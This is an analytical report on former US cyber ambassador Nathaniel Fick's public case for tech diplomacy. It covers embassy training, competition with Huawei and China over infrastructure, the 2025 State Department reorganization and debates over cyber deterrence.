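# Nathaniel Fick's interviews and podcast appearances on tech diplomacy

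## Fick's post, his public appearances and his case for tech diplomacy

Nathaniel Fick was the first US Ambassador at Large for Cyberspace and Digital Policy, the State Department's senior diplomat for technology. He took office on September 21, 2022 and left on January 20, 2025, when the Biden administration ended. He worked on tech diplomacy, the part of foreign policy that deals with cybersecurity, digital infrastructure, AI and other emerging technologies. The post was new, and Fick spent a good deal of his time explaining to think-tank audiences, reporters and podcast hosts why a foreign ministry needed one. He has continued to do so since leaving office, as an investor and a think-tank fellow.

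Fick came from outside the Foreign Service. He earned a classics degree at Dartmouth and became a Marine infantry officer, leading one of the first American units in Afghanistan after September 11 and later serving in Iraq. His memoir of those years, *One Bullet Away*, was a bestseller. He ran the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, from 2009 to 2012. He was then chief executive of Endgame, a cybersecurity software company, from 2012 until the software firm Elastic bought it in 2019, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Nathaniel C. Fick* (2024), an official biography.

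Fick draws on his time in the Marines and at Endgame in his arguments. In *U.S. Ambassador Nate Fick* (2024), an episode of Microsoft president Brad Smith's podcast Tools and Weapons, he said that in his twenties he had experienced some of the consequences of diplomacy failing at the policy level, and that diplomacy must therefore be the country's tool of first resort. Endgame convinced him that companies, rather than government laboratories, now build most of the technology that matters and own most of what attackers target.

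Fick led the Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy, which opened in April 2022. He described its remit to reporters at the Defense Writers Group (2023) as cybersecurity, digital policy and emerging technology. Digital policy covered "the guts of the internet", meaning cables, data centers, satellites and wireless networks. Emerging technology meant AI, quantum science and biotechnology. An office for digital freedom worked across all three areas to keep the policies tied to human rights. He counted 115 staff, with about 30 more to come. A month earlier, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Advancing Cyber Diplomacy* (2023), he had said 120 or 130.

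That is a small office by State Department standards. It was also created late. Niloo Razi, an investor who chaired the next session at the Council, pointed out that Estonia had appointed a cyber ambassador five years before Fick took his oath. But the bureau had high rank, because it reported directly to the deputy secretary of state. Fick called this arrangement an attempt to "incubate something inside a big bureaucracy that will endure."

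### Where he made the case

Fick's main public conversations, in order:

- **October 2022:** CyberScoop's *From ‘Generation Kill’ to driving digital diplomacy*, his first extended interview in the post.
- **February 2, 2023:** a public discussion, German Marshall Fund's *The Foreign Policy of Technology, with Ambassador Nate Fick*.
- **March 14, 2023:** the Hurford lecture at the Council on Foreign Relations, a conversation with Amna Nawaz of the PBS NewsHour and then with members.
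- **April 12, 2023:** an on-the-record breakfast with national security reporters, the Defense Writers Group.
- **Mid-2023:** two think-tank events, Hudson Institute's *US Leadership in Tech Diplomacy* and FDD's *Bolstering America’s Cyber Diplomacy Capabilities*, and an interview with Ravi Agrawal for the live series of Foreign Policy.
- **October 23, 2023:** a podcast with Jim Lewis and Chris Painter, CSIS's *A New Strategy for Digital Diplomacy*.
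- **January 8, 2024:** Brad Smith's podcast, Tools and Weapons.
- **May 2024:** a talk with Kat Duffy on the new US international cyberspace strategy, Council on Foreign Relations' *San Francisco Meeting*.
- **November 2024:** a talk at Bowdoin College in Maine.
- **January 2025:** an exit interview with WIRED.
- **2025:** "To Catch a Thief", a podcast series on Chinese hacking.
- **November 12, 2025:** a public conversation at Dartmouth.
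- **December 17, 2025:** a podcast on civic duty, The Public Service Project's *On Civic Duty and Public-Private Partnerships with Ambassador Nathaniel Fick* (2025).

Fick's exact words are easiest to check for the Hurford lecture, the Defense Writers Group breakfast and the Brad Smith episode, which all have full transcripts. Hudson and FDD also published transcripts. The CyberScoop and WIRED pieces are edited interviews. Two press accounts cover the German Marshall Fund event, FCW's *U.S. cyberspace ambassador lays out technology’s role in geopolitical contests* (2023) and Nextgov's *US Cyber Diplomat Calls for Bolstering American Advantage in Global Tech Policy* (2023). The student newspaper and the college each published an account of his Dartmouth appearance. The CSIS and Public Service Project episodes have only a few lines of written description.

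Fick's smaller appearances included a diplomats' forum in Washington, an Internet Governance Forum panel and a keynote at Carnegie Mellon. The public record of his appearances is sparse from 2026 onward. Milken Institute's *Nathaniel Fick* is a speaker profile that gives his current business title but lists no session.

Most of the hosts and audiences were friendly. Fick had briefly sat on the board of the Council on Foreign Relations and had worked on its cybersecurity task force with Adam Segal, who introduced him there. Joseph Nye, who asked the first online question, had been his professor. The moderator of the Defense Writers Group said he had been a writing fellow at CNAS, the think tank Fick helped to build. Painter, one of the two CSIS hosts, had been the State Department's top cyber diplomat from 2011 to 2017. Fick had attended Dartmouth and spent eight years on its board. Journalists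 pushed a little harder. When Nawaz asked what it was like to confront Chinese officials, he started telling a funny story about Russian diplomats whom nobody would sit with at lunch, and she brought him back to China.

The Microsoft episode needs more care because Microsoft produces the podcast, and the conversation covered how governments should handle AI companies, including Microsoft. It also covered a cyberattack on Albania, where Microsoft's engineers had worked with US diplomats. Fick called that "a shining example of what good partnership looks like." He may well be right, but nobody in the conversation had a reason to ask what governments give up when they rely on a large vendor in an emergency. In the same episode, Fick advised listeners to discount people who are "patently talking their own book," and it is fair to apply that rule to both him and the host.

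Since late 2025 Fick has had a commercial interest in technology policy. Cerberus (2025), an investment firm with about $70 billion in assets, announced on December 3 that he would be chief strategy officer for equities. He would work on its private equity and venture capital investments and on a supply chain strategy aimed at national and economic security. In the announcement Fick said the firm's approach "aligns closely with the work I've been committed to for years." He is also a distinguished senior fellow at CNAS, and CNAS's *Nathaniel Fick* says he invests in companies "critical to national security and resilience." Such companies stand to gain if governments take his advice on technology.

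The order of events counts in his favor, though. He told CyberScoop in October 2022, three years before Cerberus hired him, that most of the talent and inventive capacity is in the private sector. He had just spent a decade selling security software, however, so his belief has never been entirely disinterested. The Dartmouth's *Former U.S. ambassador-at-large Nathaniel Fick ’99 praises America’s ‘successful innovation economy’* (2025) quotes him, three weeks before the appointment, as "a little queasy" about the power of technology companies, which face none of the checks that bind a government, and that view doesn't suit a technology investor especially well.

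### "Technology is eating foreign policy now"

The line comes from Tools and Weapons and adapts the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's remark that software is eating the world. Fick meant that technology is now an important part of any serious diplomatic work, whether on human rights, climate or arms control.

Fick had been making this argument since his first weeks in the job, and its structure is clearest in the early version he gave CyberScoop. He said that diplomacy is the tool of first resort and that technology is reshaping everything. Technology is therefore "not a vertical" with its own experts, like East Asia or arms control, but a "lateral cross-cutting substrate" that informs all the rest of foreign policy. Because of that reach, he argued, the United States needs allies on every part of it, and the department that deals with allies should lead.

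So Fick's argument began partly as a bid for a State Department role in cyber policy. He told CyberScoop outright that this was his case for "why State has to be involved," at a time when the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, the Commerce Department and the White House all had a hand in that policy. This motive helps explain why he put the argument so absolutely, though it doesn't count against it. At the Defense Writers Group, he challenged anyone present to name one area of American diplomacy that did not involve technology.

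The challenge is too easy to win if taken literally, because money, law and language also get into every area of diplomacy, and nobody concludes that every ambassador must be an economist. The claim has consequences only if technology matters more than other things that are everywhere. Fick offered a reason to think so at the same breakfast. He said a country's ability to innovate looks more like geography or demography than like GDP or military strength. Geography shapes what a country can become, including its wealth and military power. In his view innovation now does the same, so a government that treats technology as a side topic is neglecting the source of its future power.

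The comparison is good on cause but weaker on permanence, because a country keeps its coastline but can lose a technological lead in twenty years, as in Fick's own favorite example, the Western collapse in telecommunications equipment. This weakness probably helps his practical point, since an advantage that can vanish needs more looking after.

Although Fick was setting up a bureau of technology specialists, he told the Council on Foreign Relations, "If we build a vertical of excellence in technology diplomacy we have failed." If technology runs through everything the department does, it can't just hire experts and send them the hard questions. An officer on the East Asia desk who passes along every question about a mobile network is giving up part of the job. Fick called his bureau a "service provider organization", meant to equip the people in the embassies.

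He applied the same reasoning to the rest of government. The United States has no digital ministry, and he told the Council he liked it that way, as long as someone made sure the orchestra "produces music, not noise." He also applied it to international bodies. At the Defense Writers Group, he rejected the idea of a new club of tech democracies and preferred to work technology into existing organizations such as the OECD.

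If everyone is expected to have a skill, nobody may learn it in depth. Fick's practice was more moderate than his slogan, because he also hired specialists. He used a special authority from Congress to bring in 25 people from outside without the usual procedure. He valued their commercial experience as much as their technical knowledge, because they had to work out joint plans with companies. He objected to a department in which only the specialists understood the subject.

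### Spreading the skill

His main tool was a course in cyber and digital policy at the Foreign Service Institute, the department's school for diplomats in Arlington, Virginia. Fick spoke to every class. He told Tools and Weapons that he began by reassuring students that he wanted them because they were diplomats, and that nobody wanted to turn them into software engineers. The course covered the basics of the core technologies, the relevant international law and human rights principles, and real cases. Students also met with companies and civil society groups. The bureau ran the course four times in 2023 and planned to run it four more times in 2024.

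The State Department aimed to have a trained officer in every US embassy by the end of 2024. Fick told the Defense Writers Group that the latest round of training had drawn several applicants for each seat. By October 2023 the department had filled half of the posts, according to Meridian (2023), the Washington diplomacy center where he gave a progress report. This is a modest measure of progress, because Fick spoke of a "basically trained officer" with some understanding of the issues. The count shows how many embassies have such an officer, but not how much each officer knows.

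In 2023 the bureau set up a cash prize for tech diplomacy, open to everyone from career diplomats to embassies' local staff. Fick used the first winner, a young officer who had been in Tirana when hackers hit the Albanian government, as an example of what one such person could do. He credited the officer's fast and precise reports to Washington with speeding up the American response "almost single-handedly". Fick chaired the selection committee and was praising his own program, so his claim deserves some skepticism. But his explanation makes sense, because a cable from someone who understands both the attack and the local politics saves headquarters days of asking questions.

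Besides training people, Fick wanted ambitious people to seek out the work, and he borrowed an idea for this from the military. In the 1970s and 1980s, several American special operations went badly because the armed services did not work well together. The Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986 required officers to serve in a joint post before they could become generals or admirals. Fick said that the weakest tenth of colonels used to hide in joint posts until retirement, but that after the law passed, the top tenth sought out those posts.

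He wanted the same incentive at the State Department. On April 11, 2023, the department created a skill code for cyber, digital and emerging technology, so that an officer's record would show a tour in a designated technology post. He had first proposed at his confirmation hearing that every credible candidate for ambassador, anywhere in the world, should have shown some grasp of technology. In January 2024 he said on Tools and Weapons that the department had put this language into its selection criteria for ambassadors.

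The analogy is imperfect because Goldwater-Nichols was a statute, which officers could not ignore and still get a first star, while Fick's version was wording in a department's criteria. Presidents choose ambassadors and the Senate confirms them, and a later administration can change the wording or ignore it. Fick knew the project was vulnerable. He told Smith that political appointees are "short-termers" and that the most important thing he could do was to make the work last without him.

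### After January 2025

The bureau soon lost the form Fick had given it. In April 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced a departmental reorganization that moved the bureau from the deputy secretary to the office for economic growth, as Nextgov's *State Department moves cyber and intelligence bureaus under agencywide reorg* (2025) reported. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, called this a demotion. FedScoop noticed that the new organization chart no longer showed the Foreign Service Institute, home of Fick's course, as a separate office, though the department would not say which offices it was closing and which it was merging.

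A former official told Nextgov that the plan had been to add the department's science and technology staff, including AI specialists, to the bureau (*State Department cuts hit cyber diplomats doing international engagements*, 2025). But in July the Supreme Court lifted a lower court's block on the layoffs, and most of the people due to move lost their jobs.

The bureau lost between nine and eleven of its well over a hundred staff on July 11, 2025, according to three people who spoke to Cybersecurity Dive. Five of them came from the eight-person team for bilateral and regional affairs, which dealt with particular countries. The department also reassigned the bureau's acting head and moved to dismiss Liesyl Franz, its senior official for international cyberspace security. The restructuring changed the bureau more than the staff losses did. The cybersecurity diplomats moved to a new Bureau of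 Emerging Threats. The digital freedom office effectively closed, and many of its staff moved to the under secretary for public diplomacy. Fick's old bureau kept internet governance, technical standards and the management of foreign cyber aid.

A department spokesperson defended the reorganization as a whole by saying that many of the offices it would eliminate were duplicative or had outlived their purpose. Fick wanted to send trained people out to the embassies while keeping technology policy together in Washington, so the reorganization did not carry out his idea that technology belongs in everything, though it could be read as doing so. Aspen Digital's *The Future of U.S. Cyber Diplomacy* gives similar reasons for the original design: security, economic and human rights questions online overlap, and a single office helps the department avoid disputes over who handles them and present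 a consistent position. The reorganization divided that work in Washington. Painter, who had run the predecessor office and so had some stake in the matter, told Cybersecurity Dive that the split was "a recipe for turf wars". Other experts in the same article expected slower responses to major hacks. These forecasts were made within days of the cuts, and several of the article's sources were anonymous.

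The embassy officers may outlast the other half of the plan, because they belong to the wider Foreign Service and keep their training when they change posts. But their reports are less useful if fewer people in Washington can act on them.

In January 2024, Fick told the Tools and Weapons podcast that nobody at State would shrug and say they didn't understand "this China stuff", and that it could not be acceptable to say so about technology. In November 2025, ten months after leaving office, he said nearly the same thing at Dartmouth. According to The Dartmouth, he added that people "still feel like it's okay" to walk into a meeting and say they don't understand technology. If he is right, two years of courses, codes and criteria had not changed the habit he most wanted to end.

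The ambassador's post stood empty for more than a year and a half before the Senate confirmed Adam Cassady on August 7, 2026. Cassady was a senior official at the National Telecommunications and Information Administration and had earlier worked at the Federal Communications Commission. The Senate had confirmed Fick [unanimously four years before](#), as The Hill's *Senate confirms first-ever cyber ambassador* reported. Cassady's vote was 51 to 47, but it covered a package of some 70 nominees, so it is poor evidence of how senators felt about him or the job. He seems to meet Fick's standard of technical fluency comfortably. But both Nextgov's *Senate confirms Adam Cassady to run State Department cyberspace bureau* (2026) and Matishak, in *US cyber ambassador nominee Cassady confirmed in Senate*, described his authority under the new structure as unclear.

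## Winning over undecided countries and competing with China on infrastructure

The Washington Times (2023) reported that Fick, speaking at the German Marshall Fund on February 2, 2023, advised American officials to drop "you're with us or against us" talk about technology. His advice concerned what he called middle-ground states, which have sided with neither the United States nor China and Russia on technology. Many have deliberately stayed unaligned for decades, and he said an anti-China or anti-Russia message "doesn't resonate" with them.

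He made the case more fully at the Council on Foreign Relations six weeks later, when a member asked how his bureau divided its time between allies, adversaries and the countries in between. Fick said he would start every conversation with the benefits of technology, such as longer lives, better schools and better health care. Allies would already agree with that. He said pounding the table would not work on a small government in Southeast Asia any more than it did on his teenage daughters, but that government could sign up for its own citizens' sake without appearing to give in to Washington.

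At the Defense Writers Group, Fick gave the strategic reason for making a positive offer. Small states in China's shadow need "maneuvering room" to side with the United States, and a positive offer lets them do so without appearing to have chosen. Fick did want them to choose, and the friendly framing was meant to make that choice easier for them at home and with Beijing.

Critics could object that this advice plays down real threats. A government that hears only about better schools may not understand what it risks by buying from a Chinese supplier. The Washington Times reported Fick's advice alongside mentions of Russian ransomware and Chinese technology theft, and the danger has not shrunk since. House testimony published by FDD (2025) described disruptive Chinese capabilities already inside American and allied energy, transport and communications systems.

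Fick replied that he didn't want anyone to ignore the risks, only to lead with something more attractive. He raised the risks himself in *The United States’ International Cyberspace and Digital Policy Strategy*, a State Department press briefing in May 2024, where he told foreign reporters that China was holding critical infrastructure at risk and that this was dangerous and escalatory. So his advice was about how to open the conversation, and on that narrow point it seems sound.

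A government that fully follows Fick's standard for a safe network has to pick a side, however politely Washington makes the offer. Fick wanted countries to buy trusted infrastructure, meaning cables, mobile networks, satellites and data centers from suppliers that the US government considers free of control by a hostile state. He told Eric Geller in The Record's *America's cyber ambassador on how to spend $50 million in foreign aid* that it made no sense to run a trusted wireless network beside a Huawei data center connected by a Huawei cable. This is reasonable engineering, but a country may try to stay neutral by buying its cables from one side and its mobile network from the other, and Fick's standard rules that out.

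### How Huawei won

Fick's argument about infrastructure rests on a story about telecommunications equipment, which he told at the Council and again at the Defense Writers Group. It goes like this:

1. In the early to mid-1990s, companies in the United States, Western Europe and South Korea led the world in wireless networks. He listed Ericsson, Nokia, Samsung, Alcatel, Lucent, Bell Labs and Motorola.
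2. The Chinese government subsidized Huawei for about two decades, so Huawei could sell equipment at prices its rivals found hard to match.
3. The rivals cut their own prices to keep customers, and their profit margins shrank.
4. With less profit, they spent less on research, and their next products were weaker than they would have been.
5. Some firms left the market, and operators around the world had fewer alternatives to Huawei.

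The steps reinforce one another. It is sensible for a buyer to take the cheaper bid, but enough of these purchases drive out a competitor that the buyer might want ten years later. This is why Fick thought governments had to step in before a lead was gone. He told the defense reporters that China was already repeating the method in other technologies, and that the thought of it in synthetic biology "gives me chills."

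In the second telling he added the theft of intellectual property and partly blamed the West, which he said "took our eye off the ball" and failed to cooperate. He could have blamed the West more. Lucent's collapse began with the telecom crash of 2000 and 2001, when Huawei still sold little outside China. Chinese subsidies may explain why the survivors struggled to recover, but they can't explain every failure on his list. A policy of matching those subsidies would not have saved a company from its own bad lending or a burst bubble.

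### Answering the lower price

Huawei's equipment was still cheaper, and at the Council Fick had to explain why a poorer country should pay more. He asked buyers to consider the total cost of ownership: the purchase price, support over the life of the network, the terms of the loans that often come with Chinese equipment, and the political risk of depending on the supplier. Once a government adds these up, he said, "the calculus starts to change." He thought the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure program, had lost appeal as borrowers saw the long-term costs, which made his conversations much easier than they would have been ten years earlier.

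The argument is correct as accounting, but it is hard to act on for a minister who has to connect a province before the next election, because the extra costs are uncertain and come later. Fick said that even allies had shown an uneven willingness "to pay more" for trusted equipment. When the host, Amna Nawaz, brought up Huawei gear in German cell towers, he said that remediation plans existed but ran into "budgetary and operational realities." By spring 2024 he was telling The Record that it was up to the United States to make Western vendors cost-competitive. He had first argued that Western equipment was the better buy once all the costs were counted, but now he was saying that somebody had to cover the price difference.

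The State Department's *United States International Cyberspace & Digital Policy Strategy* (2024) had also acknowledged that cost often decides these purchases, and it proposed two ways to lower it. The first was Open RAN, a mobile network design with open connections between parts, which lets operators mix suppliers and lets new companies sell one component without building a whole system. The second was to use small amounts of aid to attract private money. The Digital Invest program had used $8.45 million of government funding to help its partners raise more than $300 million for internet and digital finance companies that use secure equipment.

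Fick also wanted his own aid account. He complained to the Defense Writers Group that ordinary foreign assistance was too slow for responding to cyberattacks, and that much of it could not go to military or police organizations, which handle such attacks in many countries. His model was the counterterrorism account Congress set up after September 11. Congress created the new fund in December 2023 and put $50 million into it in March 2024.

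Fick told The Record that he would favor "consequential middle-ground states", which were partly aligned with the United States and partly open to persuasion by its adversaries, and that he would rather do a few projects well than spread the money thin. He also resisted earmarks, which would have let Congress choose the projects. By the autumn of 2024 the bureau was finalizing nine projects worth almost $35 million from several accounts, as Martin Matishak reported in The Record's *State Department cyber bureau preps funding blitz aimed at boosting allies' defenses*. Requests from other governments had reached about $500 million, so the bureau could fund only a few projects as examples.

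### Costa Rica and Tuvalu

Fick gave two such examples in his exit interview with WIRED in January 2025, the first of which was Costa Rica. After a Russian ransomware gang attacked the country's government in 2022, the United States sent response teams and money. The State Department and the Pentagon then began helping Costa Rica set up its own cybersecurity operations center. Costa Rica later chose Western suppliers for its 5G network, and Fick said investment followed.

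Costa Rica also helped the United States make its case to other countries. In spring 2024 the two hosted a workshop on 5G for 15 countries and several telecom companies, where Fick expected to learn which governments were about to ask for bids. When ransomware hit Costa Rica's state fuel company, Recope, in November 2024, American help came quickly. The bureau had designed FALCON for this sort of emergency. It is an arrangement with private incident-response firms that aims to get help to a partner within 48 hours of a request. Fick regretted that technical aid had taken months to arrive after earlier attacks elsewhere.

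Costa Rica chose its supplier after receiving help, which fits his argument. But The Record described the country as a close cyber ally of the United States, and Russian criminals had just attacked it, so it would be surprising if it had turned to Huawei. The case is decent evidence that practical aid strengthens a friendship, but weaker evidence that it wins over an undecided government.

Fick's other example is Tuvalu, a Pacific island state of about 11,000 people that had relied on satellites and was getting its first undersea cable. No company would lay one for so few customers, but Google was laying some 25,000 kilometers of trunk cable across the Pacific, and the United States and other governments in the region could pay modest sums to add branches to the islands. Adding a branch costs far less while the trunk is being laid than it does later. A second phase was to bring data centers,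 so that island governments could move their records to the cloud as Ukraine had done before the Russian invasion. Fick called the wider project "extraordinary" for its reach and for how long the cables would last.

Tuvalu wasn't undecided either, since it was one of about a dozen states that recognized Taiwan instead of Beijing. Still, its case better illustrates what Fick meant by a positive offer. The United States and its partners offered a connection that the market would never have supplied, so nobody had to lecture the islanders about Chinese equipment.

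Fick forecast in the same interview that more countries would choose Western vendors. European rules have moved in that direction. In July 2024, Germany's mobile operators agreed with the government to remove Chinese components from their core networks by the end of 2026 and replace the Chinese management systems in the rest of their networks by the end of 2029. In January 2026, the European Commission proposed making the removal of high-risk suppliers compulsory across the EU. But these are rich countries acting under security rules, and Fick's forecast was more interesting for countries without such rules.

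The evidence there supports Fick less well. Huawei's revenue rose by more than a fifth in 2024, to about 862 billion yuan, so the pressure has not broken the company. Roughly 70 percent of that revenue came from China, and much of it from phones, so the total is a poor guide to who is buying its networks abroad. *Cyber Conundrum* (2026) looked at a wider set of technologies, including AI, batteries and semiconductors, and concluded that Beijing now gives countries in the middle "viable alternatives" on many of them. If that is right, price is no longer China's only advantage, and Fick has to make his total-cost argument against products that are good as well as cheap.

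### Cloud computing and digital solidarity

Fick worried that untrusted vendors could fill a gap in cloud computing, as they had in 5G telecom equipment, if the United States and the European Union quarreled over privacy and over where companies must store data. American companies led in cloud computing, but he told the Council that he would gladly see a European, Japanese, Korean or Australian rival grow to the same size.

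He took the European complaint seriously. He recalled Margrethe Vestager, then an executive vice president of the European Commission, saying at a ministerial meeting that the partnership would work only if the two sides liked each other, and not because neither liked "the third guy." Nextgov reported that he told the German Marshall Fund audience a federal privacy law would strengthen American foreign policy. He also assured European colleagues that one would come, but Congress did not pass one while he was in office.

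The comparison with Huawei is looser than he made it sound. Huawei won on price against companies with thin margins, whereas the American cloud companies are among the most profitable in the world. If European governments shut them out, European firms would probably benefit most, since the same governments are restricting Chinese suppliers. The warning makes more sense for poorer countries. The State Department admitted in its strategy that cloud providers from authoritarian states are often more responsive to local economic needs, and offer subsidies, local facilities and training in one package.

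That strategy, published in May 2024, was the first American international strategy on these issues in more than a decade, and Fick's bureau had spent over a year on it. It was built around digital solidarity, in which partner countries support one another's digital security and capacity instead of each seeking self-sufficiency. In practice this meant aligning regulations and technical standards, buying from trusted suppliers, helping partners develop their own skills and aiding them after an attack. Fick told the foreign reporters that every country and company, however large, needed partners, and that the United States should offer "a more compelling option" without forcing anyone to choose between technology systems. The strategy made his middle-ground argument from 2023 official policy, almost word for word.

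The rival idea was digital sovereignty, in which a country controls its own data, infrastructure and rules, often by favoring domestic companies. Fick called it "an attractive mirage" at a session with reporters in San Francisco, according to InformationWeek's *Questions for the Bureau for Cyberspace and Digital Policy* (2024). The year before, he had argued at the Defense Writers Group that supply chains, minerals and expertise are spread across the world, so a country that tries to own all of them will fail.

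The reporters in San Francisco asked how the strategy's support for an open internet fit with the new American law to force the sale of TikTok. Fick said that TikTok was a special case of national security and that a forced sale was not a ban. That may be true, but a government in Europe or Africa that wants its health records off American servers can also call its case special, and the strategy did not explain who decides. It also did not help that the State Department listed "digital sovereignty and protectionism" together as things that block markets, which reflects the perspective of a country whose companies own most of the cloud.

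Two years later the demand for sovereignty had grown, and much of it was aimed at the United States. CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026), by Ruby Scanlon and Vivek Chilukuri, described governments that worried about Chinese hacking but also feared that Washington could reach their data or have American companies switch off their services. In February 2026 delegates from more than 100 countries adopted a declaration in favor of "complete independence" from foreign technology platforms. The Trump administration replied that real sovereignty in AI means owning and using the best technology, by which it meant American technology. Scanlon and Chilukuri thought this would satisfy no one. They recommended encryption tools that hide a customer's data even from the cloud company, models that a country can run on its own machines, and a real share of the work for local firms.

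Examples from Fick's own think tank, which could be expected to agree with him on some points, support his engineering argument. When Iranian strikes knocked out two of Amazon's three data centers in the United Arab Emirates, the country's rules on keeping data at home limited the use of backups abroad, and banks and payment systems went down. The rules were meant to strengthen sovereignty, but they left the country with less control in the crisis. Fick's political argument is weaker. Solidarity requires the smaller partner to depend on the larger one, and even if independence is a mirage, as he says, the larger partner may not be reliable.

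### The warning against withdrawal

Fick's first diplomatic trip was to Bucharest in autumn 2022, to seek votes for Doreen Bogdan-Martin, the American candidate to lead the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). This UN agency began in 1865 to make telegraph systems work together, and its members still settle technical standards there. A Chinese official was stepping down as its head. Bogdan-Martin's opponent was a former Russian deputy minister and Huawei executive, which Fick compared to a comic book script. She won, and he counted it as the bureau's first victory. A few months later he told the German Marshall Fund that when the United States leaves such bodies, "others fill the void."

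In January 2025, as he was leaving office, Fick repeated this point to WIRED as advice to the next administration, saying that Russia and China would take over multilateral bodies if Washington left them.

On January 7, 2026, President Trump ordered the United States out of 66 international organizations. The administration called them redundant, mismanaged and wasteful, according to PBS's *U.S. will leave 66 international organizations as Trump further retreats*. Just Security's *U.S. Withdrawal from International Cyber Organizations Weakens Global Cooperation Against Cyber Threats* pointed out that three of them deal with cybersecurity or related threats: the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which coordinates help for countries building up their defenses; the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments committed to human rights on the internet; and the European Centre of Excellence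 for Countering Hybrid Threats. Komaitis (2026), in *Trump Ends America’s Leadership on Internet Freedom*, argued that the Freedom Online Coalition was more strategically important than its place on a list dominated by climate and development bodies suggested.

The financial change is small. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Selective Exit From Global Groups Is Tamer Than Feared* (2026) reported a calculation by Brett Schaefer of the conservative American Enterprise Institute that the 66 bodies accounted for less than 3 percent of what the United States gave to international organizations in 2023. Fick was concerned about influence, which budgets measure badly, but his warning doesn't fit these three exits very well. Russia and China can hardly take over a coalition for internet freedom or a center that European and NATO countries run to counter them. The ITU, where the contest he described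 takes place, was not on the list.

Middle-ground states have not simply moved to the other side, either. Russia has pushed at the UN for a new cyber treaty, but according to an article in Lawfare, most developing and middle-ground states were unwilling to start negotiating one, partly because they dislike having several parallel processes. The withdrawals do, however, remove part of what the United States offers these countries. It is now absent from a forum set up to arrange help for countries that want it with their defenses, and governments deciding whether to rely on American technology have one more reason to wonder how long American commitments last.

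Washington has kept more of the commercial side. In April 2026 the Commerce Department began taking applications from American companies for help selling complete AI systems abroad. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee has also approved a bill for a State Department program, to be run by Fick's old bureau, that would help foreign governments buy trusted technology from the United States and its allies.

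## Deterrence, norms and aid in cyberspace

People will still try to break into trusted equipment, and Fick wanted to discourage them through cyber deterrence, which means threatening attackers with consequences of any kind or making their attacks likely to fail. He wanted the government to use all of its power, including diplomatic, economic and if necessary military power, to prevent an attack or keep it from escalating. At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2023, he said deterrence should not mean "cyber tit for cyber tat", where a country answers one hack with another.

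He explained why he thought this could work in CyberScoop's *Deterrence in cyberspace is possible — and ‘urgent’ — amid ‘alarming’ hybrid attacks*, an interview from between June and October 2024. It came soon after his remark about foreign influence on social media, which Nextgov's *Most Americans unaware of foreign intel operations’ scope on social media* (2024) reported in June, and before Moldova's October referendum on joining the European Union. There is a person behind every connection, he said, and people weigh costs against benefits in everything they do, so a threat can work even if it has nothing to do with computers. That September he told a Washington summit that humans are "deterrable in almost every case" (Meeks, *Nathaniel Fick, Brad Medairy Discuss Global Cyber Challenges, Partnerships at Billington Event*, 2024).

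Fick told the Defense Writers Group that the old just-war rules of proportionality and non-combatant immunity should be "sacred" online too, and that the United States does not hold civilian infrastructure at risk. A country that follows those rules can't answer an attack on its water supply by attacking the other side's, so it has to threaten a different response.

Fick thought the United States had been bad at making such threats. He described a "25 year old deterrent hole" in which adversaries stole company secrets, interfered in elections and harassed journalists because they knew they could get away with it.

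### Whether the threats work

At the Council, James Siebens of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, asked where the threshold of armed conflict lies. Fick said that a cyberattack that kills hospital patients or makes planes collide clearly crosses it, and that merely annoying behavior clearly does not. He left the cases in between vague, partly on purpose. He also admitted that adversaries are good at approaching the threshold gradually, and that a step that looks small today might have seemed outrageous a year earlier.

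Vagueness of this kind may discourage a cautious government from a very large attack, but it does little against a long series of small ones. An essay on The Republic of Agora (2025) criticized Washington for reserving the right to use all its power without making clear how, or in response to what. After attacks on water treatment facilities, the US Treasury sanctioned Iran's Revolutionary Guard, which was already under heavy sanctions. Anne Neuberger, the White House cyber adviser during Fick's tenure, later called for clear red lines and retaliation policies, according to Stanford's institute for international studies (FSI). *Beyond Denial* (Siebens and Pytlak, 2025) also argued for a more credible strategy, which the Stimson Center summarized as "genuine consequences" for states, companies and individuals. These critics share Fick's belief in deterrence and mostly object that the United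 States has not practiced it.

Another member at the Council asked why cyberattacks had caused less physical damage than experts had predicted. Fick said deterrence was part of the reason, but conceded that it probably didn't work well enough, or the country would not have suffered decades of intellectual property theft and an epidemic of ransomware. He also credited better defenses and the old analog equipment in many utilities. Since all three could have limited the damage, it is hard to know how much deterrence contributed.

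Later attacks support his concession. In 2024 a Russian group hacked Change Healthcare, an insurance payments platform, affecting nearly 200 million people. *Cyber Conundrum* cites a Microsoft count showing that Russian cyberattacks on NATO countries rose 25 percent in 2025.

A more radical criticism is that deterrence is the wrong strategy for most of what happens online. Emily Goldman, who has worked on cyber strategy for both US Cyber Command and the State Department, made this case to diplomats in *Cyber Diplomacy for Strategic Competition* (AFSA's The Foreign Service Journal, 2021). Under deterrence, governments wait for an attack serious enough to punish. But rivals gain through continuous small intrusions that together shift the balance of power, and no single intrusion may ever be worth a crisis. Goldman therefore considered restraint destabilizing. She wanted governments to change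 the conditions attackers work in, rather than what attackers want, by contesting them continuously and, where possible, before they get into a network.

This is a strong argument against Fick, because it predicts the theft he conceded. Joseph Nye, the political scientist who had taught Fick, gave the best short reply a year before the Council lecture. In *The End of Cyber-Anarchy?*, Nye (2022) called it simplistic to say that deterrence fails in cyberspace. He thought deterrence works differently there than with nuclear weapons, and that the alternatives had done no better.

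If Fick is right, then after a government faces a serious penalty for hacking, its hackers should try less often or pick less provocative targets, and the change should last longer than it takes them to replace their tools. If Goldman is right, attempts should hardly fall, but fewer should succeed in the networks where defenders interfered. Testing this would require counts of attempts before and after a penalty, with defenses about equally good in both periods.

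Those counts are hard to get because a group that has learned to hide looks much like one that has given up. The notes to the podcast To Catch a Thief (2025) describe how Beijing moved its most sensitive work from careless army units to more skilled operators after the Obama administration indicted Chinese military hackers. Anyone counting only the intrusions that defenders noticed could have wrongly concluded that the indictments had worked.

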